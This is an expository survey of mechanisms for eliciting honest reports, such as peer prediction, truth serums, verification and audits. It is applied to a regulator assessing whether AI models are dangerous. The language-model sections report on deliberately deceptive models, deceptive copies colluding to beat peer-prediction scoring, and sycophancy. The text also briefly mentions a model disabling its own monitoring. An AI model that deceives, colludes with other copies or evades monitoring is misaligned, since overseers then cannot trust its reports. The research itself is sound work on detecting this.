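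Mia may also know things about Tom that the regulator cannot ask about. If she sees a flag but knows that Tom was in a hurry and probably missed it, she expects him to report nothing. The regulator's score then rewards her for reporting nothing too. Miller and colleagues compare this to the problem of yes-men, employees who know something about their boss's opinion as well as about the matter at hand. No scoring rule can separate what such an employee thinks from what she expects the boss to think. Miller and colleagues propose asking about enough separate points that anything else a rater knows does not help predict the next report.

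### Testers who care about more than their average score

Under a proper score, telling the truth gives the highest score on average, which is enough for a risk-neutral tester. But a tester who cares about more than the average may prefer to lie. After seeing a flag, Mia gets either 0.812 or 0.679 by telling the truth. If she stays silent, she has a 43% chance of 0.981 and a 57% chance of 0.255. If the regulator gave a bonus to every tester who scored above 0.9, Mia could never earn it by telling the truth, so she would stay silent.

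Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, look for scores that avoid this. They require that, when the others are honest, an honest agent is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score, whatever their attitude to risk and however the principal turns scores into rewards. Zhang and colleagues find that no existing peer-prediction mechanism naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions about how the agents' signals are related.

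A simple solution is a lottery, which Miller and colleagues had already proposed for risk-averse raters. The regulator uses Mia's score as her chance of winning a fixed prize. After seeing a flag, she wins with probability 0.754 if she tells the truth and 0.570 if she stays silent. Since she can only win or lose, she wants the better chance. If reporting a flag costs her $10,000, the regulator still needs to know something about her attitude to money, because the prize has to be worth enough to her to make up for that loss.

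The drawback is that the result of a single lottery is a very weak measure of how well someone worked. Zhang and colleagues study agents who answer many similar questions, and calculate the ratio of a score's response to effort to its random variation. For a score that counts agreements over 100 questions, turning the total into one lottery reduces this ratio by a factor of ten. They recover part of the loss by dividing the questions into groups, running a lottery for each and averaging the results.

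They also propose a mechanism for yes-or-no questions that needs no lottery. It fixes in advance how many answers of each kind will count. If 24 flags are expected in 100 tests and Mia reports only 10, the mechanism changes 14 of her other answers, picked at random, to flags. It then scores her by how often her answers agree with Tom's. Mia can't gain by reporting too few flags, because the mechanism adds the missing ones. Lying can only move her flags from tests Tom is more likely to flag to tests he is less likely to flag. Honesty therefore gives her the best chance of reaching any threshold score, as long as Tom is more likely to flag a test when she does.

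Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulations based on two sets of real answers, one about whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis and the other about the mood of tweets. With yes-or-no answers, their mechanism responded more strongly to effort than the others that met their standard, except when both answers were almost equally common. In a simulated workforce of 50 people, it elicited a given level of effort for less money when it paid a bonus for scores above a threshold. The result does not extend to questions with three or more possible answers. A tester also has to complete many comparable tests, so the method suits routine screening better than a single alarming discovery.

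### When the stakes become too large

The multiplier of 54 depends on tests that are quite good at telling dangerous models from safe ones. If a dangerous model raised a flag with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8, the forecasts would be 0.186 after a flag and 0.133 otherwise. These are so close that covering a cost of $10,000 would take a multiplier of about 3,500. A tester who reported no flag would then receive about $2.6 million more if the other tester also reported no flag than if he reported one.

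If the regulator can't fine the testers, it can add a constant to every score so that no payment is negative. The lowest score in the original example is 0.255, so the regulator could instead subtract 0.255 from every score, making the lowest payment zero. With the multiplier of 54, it would still pay each honest tester an average of about $32,000 per model.

Cremer and McLean's side bets can't use this remedy, because they are meant to leave each agent with nothing on average. As the correlation weakens, the possible losses grow without limit. If each neighbour thought there was a 0.51 probability that the other had the same value, each would have to risk losing about 13 on a street light worth 1. At a probability of 0.501, the possible loss would be about 125. Danau and Vinella note that the standard conditions for full extraction apply to agents who aren't protected by limited liability.

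According to Neeman, Jacques Robert showed that if bidders are risk averse or have limited liability, a seller's profit changes smoothly as their information becomes less correlated. Bidders keep some gain when their information is independent, so they must also keep some when it is nearly independent. Laffont and Martimort found similar continuity for agents who are risk neutral and have no cap on their losses but can collude. Bets with very high stakes give agents a strong motive to coordinate their reports, since each agent's payment depends heavily on the others' reports.

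### Beliefs that do not reveal preferences

Full extraction makes private information almost worthless to the person who has it. McAfee and Reny thought that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". Neeman traces the problem to a hidden assumption that agents with the same beliefs always have the same preferences. The designer needs this assumption to take an agent's whole surplus because the side bets reveal only what the agent believes about the others.

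Suppose some neighbours have no use for a street light but expect the people next door to want one. They have the same beliefs as a neighbour who does want it, so they accept the same bets. If both neighbours accept these bets, the designer still doesn't know whether either wants the light. Once their beliefs are known, one neighbour's value doesn't help predict the other's. Each can therefore deny wanting the light and hope the other pays, just as when their values were independent. Neeman proves that the designer then can't take the whole surplus, even from risk-neutral agents who have unlimited funds and don't collude.

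Economists disagree about how often this matters. Cremer and McLean's condition holds for almost all priors of a given size, but Heifetz and Neeman (2006) show in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that this conclusion depends on which set of priors one considers. A mixture of two priors from the set behind the usual result may fall outside that set.

The objection is less serious if the regulator only wants to know about red flags. One tester may lose $10,000 by reporting a flag and another $30,000, even though both would make the same prediction about Tom after seeing one. The regulator can't tell them apart, but it can choose a multiplier of about 162, which is enough to get either to report. It then learns about the flag, but overpays the tester who would lose only $10,000.

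Peer prediction fails completely if what an agent sees doesn't help predict what the others will report. Koren describes an honest-grading scheme that AI agents drafted and an automated reviewer rejected for this reason. The scheme compared each teacher's grades with a figure constructed to be independent of what that teacher had observed. A regulator would make the same mistake if it used Tom's reports to reward Mia for disclosing a danger that Tom's tests can't detect.

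## Scoring reports when the designer does not know the prior

To score Mia's report, the regulator had to know that a tester who sees a flag puts the chance of another flag at 0.567, and one who sees none at 0.137. For a new kind of test, it may not know these figures. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) cites a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that a designer who doesn't know the prior can't guarantee honesty if each agent reports only what they saw. The regulator therefore has to learn more from the testers, either by asking a second question or by comparing their reports on many models.

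### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each tester to report what they saw and to predict how many of the others will report a flag. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives the example of an academic reviewer who says whether to publish a paper and how likely other reviewers are to recommend it. Together, the two answers reveal the beliefs the designer lacked. The testers must still share a prior, but the regulator no longer has to know it.

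A tester who gives answer *k* gets this score:

ln(*x*<sub>k</sub> / *g*<sub>k</sub>) + *α* × [*x*<sub>1</sub> ln(*y*<sub>1</sub> / *x*<sub>1</sub>) + *x*<sub>2</sub> ln(*y*<sub>2</sub> / *x*<sub>2</sub>) + …]

Here *x* is the share of testers who gave each answer, *g* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *y* is the tester's own prediction. The part before the plus sign is the information score, which is positive when an answer is more common than the group predicted. The part in brackets is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The regulator chooses *α*, the weight on this score.

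Honest answers score well because people treat their own experience as evidence about other people's. Testers who have seen a flag therefore predict more flags than testers who haven't. The group's average prediction lies between the two, so each tester expects their honest answer, whether "flag" or "no flag", to be more common than the group predicts.

Suppose hundreds of testers examine one model. If it is dangerous, 80% of them report a flag, although the group's average prediction is 43%. If it is safe, 10% report a flag and the average prediction is 16%. A tester who has seen a flag thinks the model is dangerous with probability 2/3, and one who has seen none puts the probability at about 0.05. Their expected information scores are:

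| | Reports a flag | Reports no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen a flag | 0.267 | −0.570 |
| Has seen no flag | −0.399 | 0.057 |

Under the original peer-prediction method, testers scored higher if they all reported no flag than if they were all honest. Here, if everyone reports no flag and predicts that everyone else will too, the actual and predicted shares are equal and the information score is zero, while honest testers average 0.107. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck's *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates Prelec's theorem that, in a large group with a common prior, honesty gives a higher average information score than any other equilibrium.

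The prediction score can cancel this advantage. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, point out that when *α* is 1, the scores add up to zero whatever people report. Honest testers and silent ones then both average zero. If the regulator sets *α* to ½, honest testers average 0.054 points. If, as before, reporting flags costs each tester an average of $2,400 per model, a point must be worth about $45,000 before honest testers as a group do better than silent ones.

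### Small groups

Prelec's proof needs a large group, and the required size depends on the prior, which the regulator doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three agents in which, on average, an agent earns 0.298 by lying about a signal and loses 0.450 by telling the truth.

In the example of Mia and Tom, the formula for small groups rewards false alarms. With three testers, it estimates the share of flags from a single other report, after an adjustment that prevents the share from being zero. If that report is "no flag", the estimate is 1/3, well above the 0.137 that the other tester predicted, so flags look surprisingly common even though nobody reported one. A tester who has seen nothing then expects an information score of −0.52 for reporting "no flag" and 1.58 for a false alarm. If the others answer and predict honestly, it takes at least 12 testers before a false alarm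 no longer raises a tester's expected score.

Witkowski and Parkes solve this with a robust version for questions with two possible answers. It needs only three agents, so suppose a third tester, Zoe, joins Mia and Tom. The regulator asks all three the same two questions and scores Mia as follows:

1. It takes Tom's prediction and moves it up if Mia reports a flag, or down by the same amount if she doesn't. It moves the prediction as far as it can while keeping both possible results between 0 and 1.
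2. It applies the quadratic score to this adjusted forecast, using Zoe's report as the outcome.
3. It adds a quadratic score for Mia's own prediction of Zoe's report.

Suppose Tom has seen no flag and predicts 0.137. Mia's report changes this to either 0.274 or 0. If she has seen a flag, the chance that Zoe saw one, given what both Mia and Tom saw, is 0.315, which is closer to 0.274. If she has seen none, that chance is 0.109, which is closer to 0. The closer forecast scores higher on average, so Mia does best by telling the truth. The same is true if Tom has seen a flag. Overall, honesty raises Mia's expected score by 0.231 if she has seen a flag and by 0.073 if she hasn't.

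This version never makes a tester pay, but it again rewards testers for staying silent. If all three report no flag and predict none, each gets the maximum score of 2, while honest reporting averages about 1.70.

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended the method to questions with more than two answers. Witkowski and Parkes also developed a version that doesn't need a common prior, but agents must make predictions both before and after they learn the fact. A regulator could get both predictions from testers it has hired, but not from an engineer who comes forward because she has already seen something.

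Another approach uses earlier reports instead of asking for a prediction. The mechanism in *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) pays a tester for matching another tester, and pays more if the answer has been rare. Suppose a match pays 1 divided by the answer's published share. If 24% of tests produce flags but the published share is 10%, a tester who saw no flag expects 1.37 from falsely reporting one and 0.96 from telling the truth. False reports then raise the published share, and once it passes 13.7%, honesty pays more. *Peer Truth Serum* proves that with two possible answers, suitably informed agents can reach an equilibrium like this without a common prior. The published statistics become accurate in the long run, although some individual reports along the way are false.

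### Comparing reports on different models

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) designed a mechanism in which agents submit only their reports but must do several similar tasks. The regulator picks one model that both Mia and Tom have tested, then one other model from each tester's list. Both testers gain a point if their reports on the shared model agree, and lose a point if Mia's report on her other model matches Tom's report on his.

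When two honest testers report on the same model, their reports match with probability 0.136 + 0.656 = 0.792. When they report on different models, their reports match with probability 0.24² + 0.76² = 0.635. Honest testers therefore earn the difference, 0.157, on average. If both always report no flag, their reports match every time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

With the deduction, Mia gains on average from a report only if Tom is more likely than usual to make the same one. If she has seen a flag, the chance that Tom reports one is 0.567 instead of the usual 0.24, so reporting it earns her 0.327 on average and reporting none loses her the same amount. If she has seen none, reporting none earns her 0.103 on average and reporting a flag loses her the same amount.

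If each point pays more than about $15,300, the gain from honesty covers the $10,000 cost of reporting a flag. Honest testers are then also better off than silent ones, which no payment could achieve under the quadratic score. Silence is still an equilibrium, because Mia can't earn anything if Tom never reports a flag.

#### More than two answers

Now suppose the testers can report no flag, a minor flag or a severe one. A dangerous model produces each kind of flag with probability 0.4, while a safe one produces a minor flag with probability 0.08 and a severe one with probability 0.02. A tester who has seen a minor flag expects 0.114 for reporting it and 0.135 for calling it severe. Exaggerating has the higher expected score because severe flags are rarer, so the deduction for chance matches is smaller.

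Victor Shnayder and colleagues (2016) addressed this with correlated agreement, which rewards any two answers that occur together more often than chance. Here a minor flag from one tester and a severe flag from the other count as agreement. A tester who has seen a minor flag earns 0.249 on average whether she reports it as minor or severe, so she no longer gains by exaggerating, but she doesn't lose by it.

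Correlated agreement requires the regulator to know which answers tend to occur together, or to estimate this from earlier reports. The scoring rule is chosen on the assumption that everyone is honest and then kept fixed. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, compares this method with one that recalculates the rule from the reports received.

### Payment as mutual information

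Kong and Schoenebeck explained these mechanisms with a single idea, mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about one person's reports from another's. It is zero when the two sets of reports are unrelated, and it never rises when someone distorts their own reports, a rule known as the data processing inequality. If Mia replaces some of her flags with silence, nothing she does afterwards can restore the lost information.

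In the example, Shannon's standard measure of mutual information is 0.083 when both testers are honest. It falls to 0.034 if Mia hides half of her flags and to zero if she hides them all. The Dasgupta–Ghosh score is a measure of the same kind, and it falls from 0.157 to 0.078 when she hides half. Kong and Schoenebeck also used the inequality to give a much simpler proof of Prelec's theorem.

The inequality protects only against distortions of what each tester saw. Mia and Tom could still agree to flag every fourth model on the list. Their reports on the same model would then always agree, while their reports on different models would match only 62.5% of the time. Each would earn 0.375, more than twice the reward for honesty, without running a test. To prevent this, the regulator can show each tester the models in a different order and remove their names. But the testers could still coordinate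 on any feature they can both see without doing the work, such as a developer's familiar style of output.

#### How many tasks a payment needs

A regulator sees only a few reports, not the probabilities behind them, so it needs a payment whose average equals the mutual information. No finite number of reports makes this possible for Shannon mutual information. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) worked out how many shared tasks other measures of mutual information need if the designer assumes nothing about how the agents' signals are related.

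They proved that with three or fewer shared tasks, no such payment exists except one that is always zero on average. With four or five tasks and yes-or-no answers, the only measure that works, apart from changes of scale, is determinant mutual information, which Kong had proposed earlier. With six or more tasks, other measures also work.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's score needs fewer tasks because it assumes that testers who see the same model tend to agree. If Tom had misread his instructions and reported flags when he saw none, Mia would earn more by reversing her own reports.

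Kong's method avoids this assumption. With four models, the regulator splits them into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if both testers flagged the same model and neither flagged the other, −1 if one tester flagged only the first model and the other flagged only the second, and 0 otherwise. The regulator then multiplies the two scores, so two scores of −1 give 1 and consistent disagreement also counts as information.

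The stakes must be very high for testers to do better by reporting honestly than by staying silent. Honest testers average only 0.025 points on each set of four models, and reporting flags costs them an average of $9,600, so a point has to be worth about $390,000. Each tester would receive that sum about 3% of the time, owe it about 0.8% of the time, and otherwise get nothing.

Aznag and colleagues reduce the variation with a formula that uses all the reports at once and does not depend on their order. They also show that if the designer lets the number of tasks vary, a measure based on the quadratic score needs fewer than three on average, though some cases would take many more.

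### Rankings instead of flags

Paying testers simply for agreeing works badly for flags because "no flag" is usually the safer guess. It works better if the regulator asks the testers to rank several models by danger. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying agents for every pair of items they rank in the same order. If Mia ranks three models A, B, C and Tom ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs.

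Chen, Feng and colleagues assume that nothing distinguishes the items in advance. Before the tests, A and B are therefore equally likely to be the more dangerous one, so Mia has no popular answer to report in place of her own. They also assume that an agent's observations are more likely to preserve the true order of two items than to reverse it. Under these assumptions, if the others are honest, an honest ranking gives an agent the best chance of reaching any given payment, even if some agents are more accurate than others.

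The agents could still get the maximum score by all ranking the items alphabetically. Honest reports are guaranteed to get the highest score only if the agents can't coordinate using names or similar labels. The assumption that nothing distinguishes the items also fails if the testers know that one model comes from a developer with a poor record.

In simulations and on real data about people's sushi preferences, this mechanism's payments tracked the quality of the rankings more closely than the other tested mechanisms' payments did. A ranking helps a regulator decide which models to inspect first, but it doesn't show whether any of them is dangerous enough to restrict.

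### Experiments with people

Economists have tested few of these schemes on people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reviews more than 25 of them and finds limited and generally weak evidence of their effect on honesty. Most are so complex that researchers struggle to explain them to participants.

In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction mechanism, reported in *Trick or Treat*. Participants played a repeated game with one another in real time. The experimenters inferred the players' strategies from the sequence of reports using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for estimating something unseen from the behaviour it produces. Players coordinated on uninformative reports, a possibility already known from theory.

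Researchers have mostly tried the Bayesian truth serum in surveys. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested it mainly by asking people what they recognised. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used it to ask about questionable research practices. The method suits these questions because they have a few fixed answers and many people can answer them about themselves. Witkowski and Parkes note that predicting others' answers becomes harder as the number of possible answers grows.

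### Experiments with language models

AI developers have a related problem when they train language models. Human supervisors often can't tell whether a difficult answer is right, so training may reward answers that only look right. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to this problem.

One method compares several models' answers to the same question. To score one model's answer, a separate "expert" model estimates the probability of another model's answer, first without the scored answer as input and then with it. The score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The expert never evaluates whether either answer is correct.

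In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with higher peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about a sixtieth of the model's size. Training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

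Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when the model was over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the other model's answer, and a misleading answer worsens its prediction more.

The results varied with the models and the subject. An expert with 360 million parameters scored an honest model with 3 billion above its deceptive twin on 80% of questions, but in another pairing the honest model scored higher only 44% of the time. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, about 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Using a larger expert could also make the scores worse. With 7 billion parameters, the expert's scores had a slightly negative correlation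 with correctness.

#### When several models deceive

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only a single model that deceives on its own, and that collusion needs further research. They tested groups of four copies of one model with different instructions. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

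This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to have copies of a model check each other, because a flaw that makes one copy deceptive may well affect the rest. The experiments also used models from 2024 or earlier. Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive, although one had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

#### One model as its own group

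Mytsyk and colleagues apply the Bayesian truth serum to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. They sample a group of answers from one model, along with a prediction from each sample of how the group will answer, and use the truth serum score as the training reward. Before training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 23% of the time. After training, it did so 4% of the time, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

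The Peer Truth Serum had a similar effect, but two forms of the robust version for small groups did not. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers explains the difference, though they tested only four mechanisms on one dataset. The robust version's high reward for unanimity is consistent with this. The method needs no correct answers for training, but it makes a model report what it already believes, so it does not protect against a mistake the model makes consistently.

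Robertson goes further and scores a system using only its own repeated runs. The regulator gives the system the same task twice. If the two answers differ, the system loses a point. If they match, the regulator gives it new tasks until the same answer comes up again, and the system scores one point less than the number of new tasks. A system that always gives the same answer matches on the first new task and scores zero, while a consistent answer that is rare on other tasks scores highly. However, the number of runs has no upper limit. A system that consistently called dangerous models safe and safe ones dangerous would also score as well as an honest one, because the score depends on how informative the answers are and not on what the labels mean.

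### Rare and dissimilar events

Multi-task mechanisms assume that every task is an independent draw from the same distribution and that each agent uses one strategy throughout. Routine tests of similar models come close to meeting these assumptions, but safety incidents do not. If one model leaks customer data and another disables its own monitoring, the rate at which reports on the two incidents match is a poor guide to how often two witnesses of one incident would agree by chance.

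Rarity causes the most trouble when signals are noisy. Suppose only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, but the tests are no more accurate than before. Most flags are false alarms, and seeing a flag raises the chance that Tom saw one too from 0.101 to only 0.106. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, each point would have to pay about $1 million instead of $15,300 to cover the cost of reporting. If the tests never gave false alarms, seeing a flag would raise that chance to 0.8, and about $6,300 a point would be enough. So the mechanism can reward reports of very rare events if the events are unmistakable, similar to one another and likely to have other witnesses.

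The Bayesian truth serum can score answers to a single question, so it does not need a set of similar tasks, but it does need a large group of respondents. A regulator could use it to ask all of a developer's staff whether they have seen anyone withhold a test result in the past year. This one question, with a fixed set of answers, would cover many dissimilar events. The regulator could estimate from the replies how common the practice is, but could not learn what happened in any particular case.

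None of this helps with an incident that only one engineer saw. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism gives her an average score of zero whether she reports it or not, so any downside to reporting is enough to keep her silent.

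## Evidence, audits and facts that come out later

If only one engineer saw an incident, no colleague's report can support hers, but she may have kept a log or a copy of what the model produced. The reports in the mechanisms so far could be made in any state, but such hard evidence is available only in some. Much of it proves only part of the truth. A log may rule out some lies but not others, and an audit may catch a lie only half the time.

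### What each type can prove

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, gave each type of agent its own set of possible messages. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, works through their example with three types. To apply it to the developer, suppose that its model is dangerous, borderline or safe, and that it can improve its test report by one grade without leaving traces. It can then submit these reports:

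| True state | Reports the developer can submit |
|---|---|
| Dangerous | "dangerous" or "borderline" |
| Borderline | "borderline" or "safe" |
| Safe | "safe" |

The developer always wants an unrestricted release, and the regulator wants to restrict only dangerous models. For every developer to report truthfully, the regulator has to allow the release after a report of "borderline". But then the developer of a dangerous model can also report "borderline" and get its release.

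The regulator does better if it allows a release only when the developer reports "safe". The developer of a borderline model then overstates its safety by one grade and gets the release. The developer of a dangerous model can't report "safe", so its model is restricted. Every model gets the right treatment, although some of the reports are false. No truthful direct mechanism achieves this, so the revelation principle fails.

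The principle still holds if, whenever one type can pass for a second and the second can pass for a third, the first can also pass for the third. Green and Laffont called this the nested range condition. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that when the principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard, even with only two outcomes and agents who all want the same thing. NP-hard means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

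Many kinds of evidence meet the condition. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) covers evidence that an agent can hide but not fabricate. A developer with records of three successful tests can pass for one with two records, and a developer with two can pass for one with a single record, so the developer with three can also pass for one with a single record. However, Nirvikar Singh and Donald Wittman (2001) suggest that the condition may be too restrictive in economic settings. They also find that partial proof may let a buyer and a seller trade efficiently when they otherwise could not.

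Strausz restores the revelation principle by separating an agent's claims from the evidence it presents. The regulator asks the developer for the true grade and then demands a particular document. A developer that admits to a borderline model must submit a report graded "safe", which the developer of a dangerous model can't produce. The admission is truthful, and the regulator reaches the same outcome as before. This works only if the regulator can insist on a particular document or punish a developer that fails to supply it. A legal right to remain silent may prevent the regulator from doing either.

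A regulator doesn't need to be able to disprove every lie. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) calls a false report harmless if the agent gains nothing by it. In the example, the only harmful lies are reporting a dangerous model as borderline or as safe. Evidence that rules out those two lies is enough, and the regulator needs no fines or payments.

### Why silence can give an agent away

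Suppose the developer has a record that proves its model's exact danger level, *θ*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer can show or withhold the record but cannot alter it. The regulator sets a strictness equal to the danger it expects, and the developer wants as little restriction as possible. With cheap talk alone, the developer would reveal nothing.

If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would choose 0.5, so any developer with a danger level below 0.5 would do better by showing its record. The average danger among those still silent would then be 0.75, so developers below 0.75 would also come forward. The average would rise to 0.875, and the process would continue until only a developer with the worst possible model had nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling. The argument was introduced by Sanford Grossman and by Milgrom's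 *Good News and Bad News* (1981), in which buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

Unravelling requires everyone to know that the developer has the record. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the earnings. He answered that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast.

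To see the effect, let *q* be the probability that the developer has no record. A developer with good news shows its record, and one with bad news pretends to have none. At the cutoff *t* between them, showing the record must be exactly as good as silence, so *t* must equal the average danger among all silent developers, with or without records. This gives

*t* = 1 / (1 + √*q*)

If a quarter of developers have no record, the cutoff is 2/3, and a third of those with records hide them. Half of the silent developers then have no record, and their models have an average danger of 1/2. The other half are hiding records of models with an average danger of 5/6. The average of the two is 2/3, as the formula requires. If only 1% have no record, the cutoff rises to 0.91, but developers still hide the records of the most dangerous 9% of models that have them.

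If the regulator promised to treat silence as proof of the worst, every developer with a record would show it, but those without one would suffer the harshest treatment. With *q* at a quarter, the regulator's average loss would rise from 0.037 to 0.083. No other fixed response to silence does better than the 2/3 that the regulator would choose anyway, so unlike in cheap talk, the regulator gains nothing by binding itself in advance. It can gain by reducing *q*, for example by requiring developers to run certain tests and keep the results.

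The unravelling also stops when disclosure is burdensome. If every developer has a record but dislikes showing it as much as an extra 0.05 of strictness, those above 0.9 stay silent. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) uses a related model and finds that public information can lead managers to disclose more, contrary to a common intuition. This suggests that a regulator's own information need not replace voluntary reports.

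Being able to hide bad results can also encourage risky projects. With *q* at a quarter, a developer that has a record of 0.5 shows it, and the regulator's response is 0.5. Suppose the developer could instead build a model that is equally likely to have a danger level of 0.2 or 0.8. It would show a result of 0.2 and hide one of 0.8, so the regulator's response would average 0.43 when the developer has a record. The riskier model is no safer on average, but the regulator restricts it less until it learns to expect the gamble.

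Records may also take effort to obtain. *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies agents who must search for evidence, or take actions that produce it only by chance. A developer with no evidence to show may have searched and found none, or may never have searched.

### Checking only the claims that matter

A principal can pay to uncover information instead of waiting for someone to volunteer it. In 1979, Robert Townsend studied an investor who can learn what a borrower's project earned only by paying for an inspection. Suppose the earnings are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 and the borrower owes 8. If the borrower pays the 8, the investor doesn't need to inspect. If the borrower claims to have less, the investor inspects and takes whatever there is. The borrower therefore gains nothing by lying, and the investor inspects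 only when earnings are below 8, which is 40% of the time. This is an ordinary loan, and Townsend's work offered an explanation of why such contracts are common.

Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman (2014) considered a principal who has one thing to give away and can check claims at a cost, but can't use fines or payments. The principal's best rule favours one agent. Suppose teams A and B want the same research budget, A is the favourite, and a check costs 1. The principal subtracts the cost of checking from the value each team claims. If the result for B is below a threshold, say 6, A gets the budget without a check. Otherwise the principal checks the team with the higher claim and gives it the budget if the claim is true. If B exaggerates enough to win, the check exposes the lie and B gets nothing. A can't gain by lying either, because its claim matters only when the principal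 is going to check the winner.

*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) studies groups that must accept or reject a policy. It proves that a version of the revelation principle still holds when the principal can check what agents say. The principal can ask all agents for their types, provided its rules also specify whom it will check and what it will do if a check contradicts a report.

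### How large the fine must be

The AI regulator can ignore reports of D, since a developer with a safe model gains nothing by calling it dangerous. It has to worry only about reports of S. It can audit a random share of these and fine the developer if an audit reveals a lie. A risk-neutral developer has no reason to lie if

audit probability × detection probability × fine ≥ gain from lying

The developer gains $10 million by hiding a dangerous result. If the regulator audits 5% of reports and every audit finds the truth, the fine must be at least $200 million to offset that gain. If audits catch only half the lies, it must be at least $400 million. If a developer that is caught also loses its unrestricted release, the figures fall to $190 million and $390 million.

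Limited liability, or a legal cap on fines, may make these sums impossible to collect. If the developer can pay at most $30 million, the regulator has to audit a third of the reports when audits catch every lie, and two-thirds when they catch half. If audits catch only a quarter of lies, even auditing every report isn't enough.

Audits are cheap when fines are high enough. If each audit costs $500,000, auditing 5% of the reports of S costs an average of $20,000 per model, since 80% of models are safe. Without evidence, the regulator had to pay an average of $2 million per model to make the same developer indifferent. With fines limited to $30 million and perfect audits, the average cost of auditing rises to about $133,000 per model.

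The required fine also rises if audits wrongly condemn honest developers. Suppose an audit catches half the lies but also condemns 5% of honest developers. Only the difference between these rates deters lying, so the fine must be about $444 million. Each honest developer then expects to lose $1.1 million.

The calculation also assumes that the regulator carries out its audits. If nobody lies, each audit costs $500,000 and finds nothing, so a regulator that decides case by case will be tempted to stop. Suppose it gains $20 million by catching a lie and the fine is $200 million. It is willing to audit only if at least one in 40 reports of S is false. In equilibrium, it audits 5% of these reports, and about 10% of developers with dangerous models lie. A regulator that commits in advance to the same number of audits and sets a slightly higher fine can eliminate the lying.

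Better tests let a principal rely less on fines. In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel study a principal that picks a test after hearing an agent's claim. The agent's true type determines its chance of passing. They give a condition under which each type has one test that is best at screening out all the others. Under this condition, as tests improve, the profit-maximising mechanism changes smoothly from the best menu for a principal that can't verify anything to one that leaves the agent no gain from its private information.

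### When several people can produce evidence

Evidence can also help with the three engineers who care only about their bonuses, because it allows a reward that doesn't encourage false alarms. Suppose a dangerous model leaves an error log that Ana can copy, and a safe model doesn't. An $11,000 reward for the log is worth more to her than her $10,000 bonus, and she can't collect the reward when the model is safe.

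Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Implementation with Evidence*, show how far this reasoning goes. They replace Maskin monotonicity with a weaker condition that covers evidence as well as outcomes. Suppose the principal wants different outcomes in two states, but nobody's ranking of the outcomes gives it a way to tell them apart. It must then be able to expose a false claim in one of two ways:

- The evidence that should accompany the claim isn't available in the true state.
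- Someone holds evidence in the true state that wouldn't exist if the claim were true, and the principal can give that person something better than the outcome of the lie.

A false report of D fails because the log Ana should submit with it doesn't exist, and a false report of S fails because she can produce the log and claim her reward. If the bonus were already the best thing she could get, the log would be useless, since nothing would persuade her to produce it.

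With three or more agents, this condition is enough for full implementation as long as, for any outcome, at least two agents would prefer a different one. The regulator can arrange this by dividing a fixed sum among the engineers. It doesn't have to pay the reward in equilibrium. If all three report D and Ana hands over the log, the regulator restricts the release and pays nothing. She can't save her bonus by withholding the log, because the other two still report D. But the proof uses a number game like Maskin's, so the criticisms of that game apply here too.

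Under the same assumptions, the principal would gain nothing from being able to force people to hand over evidence, because rewards already achieve everything that compulsion could. Compulsion can help when the principal cannot offer rewards.

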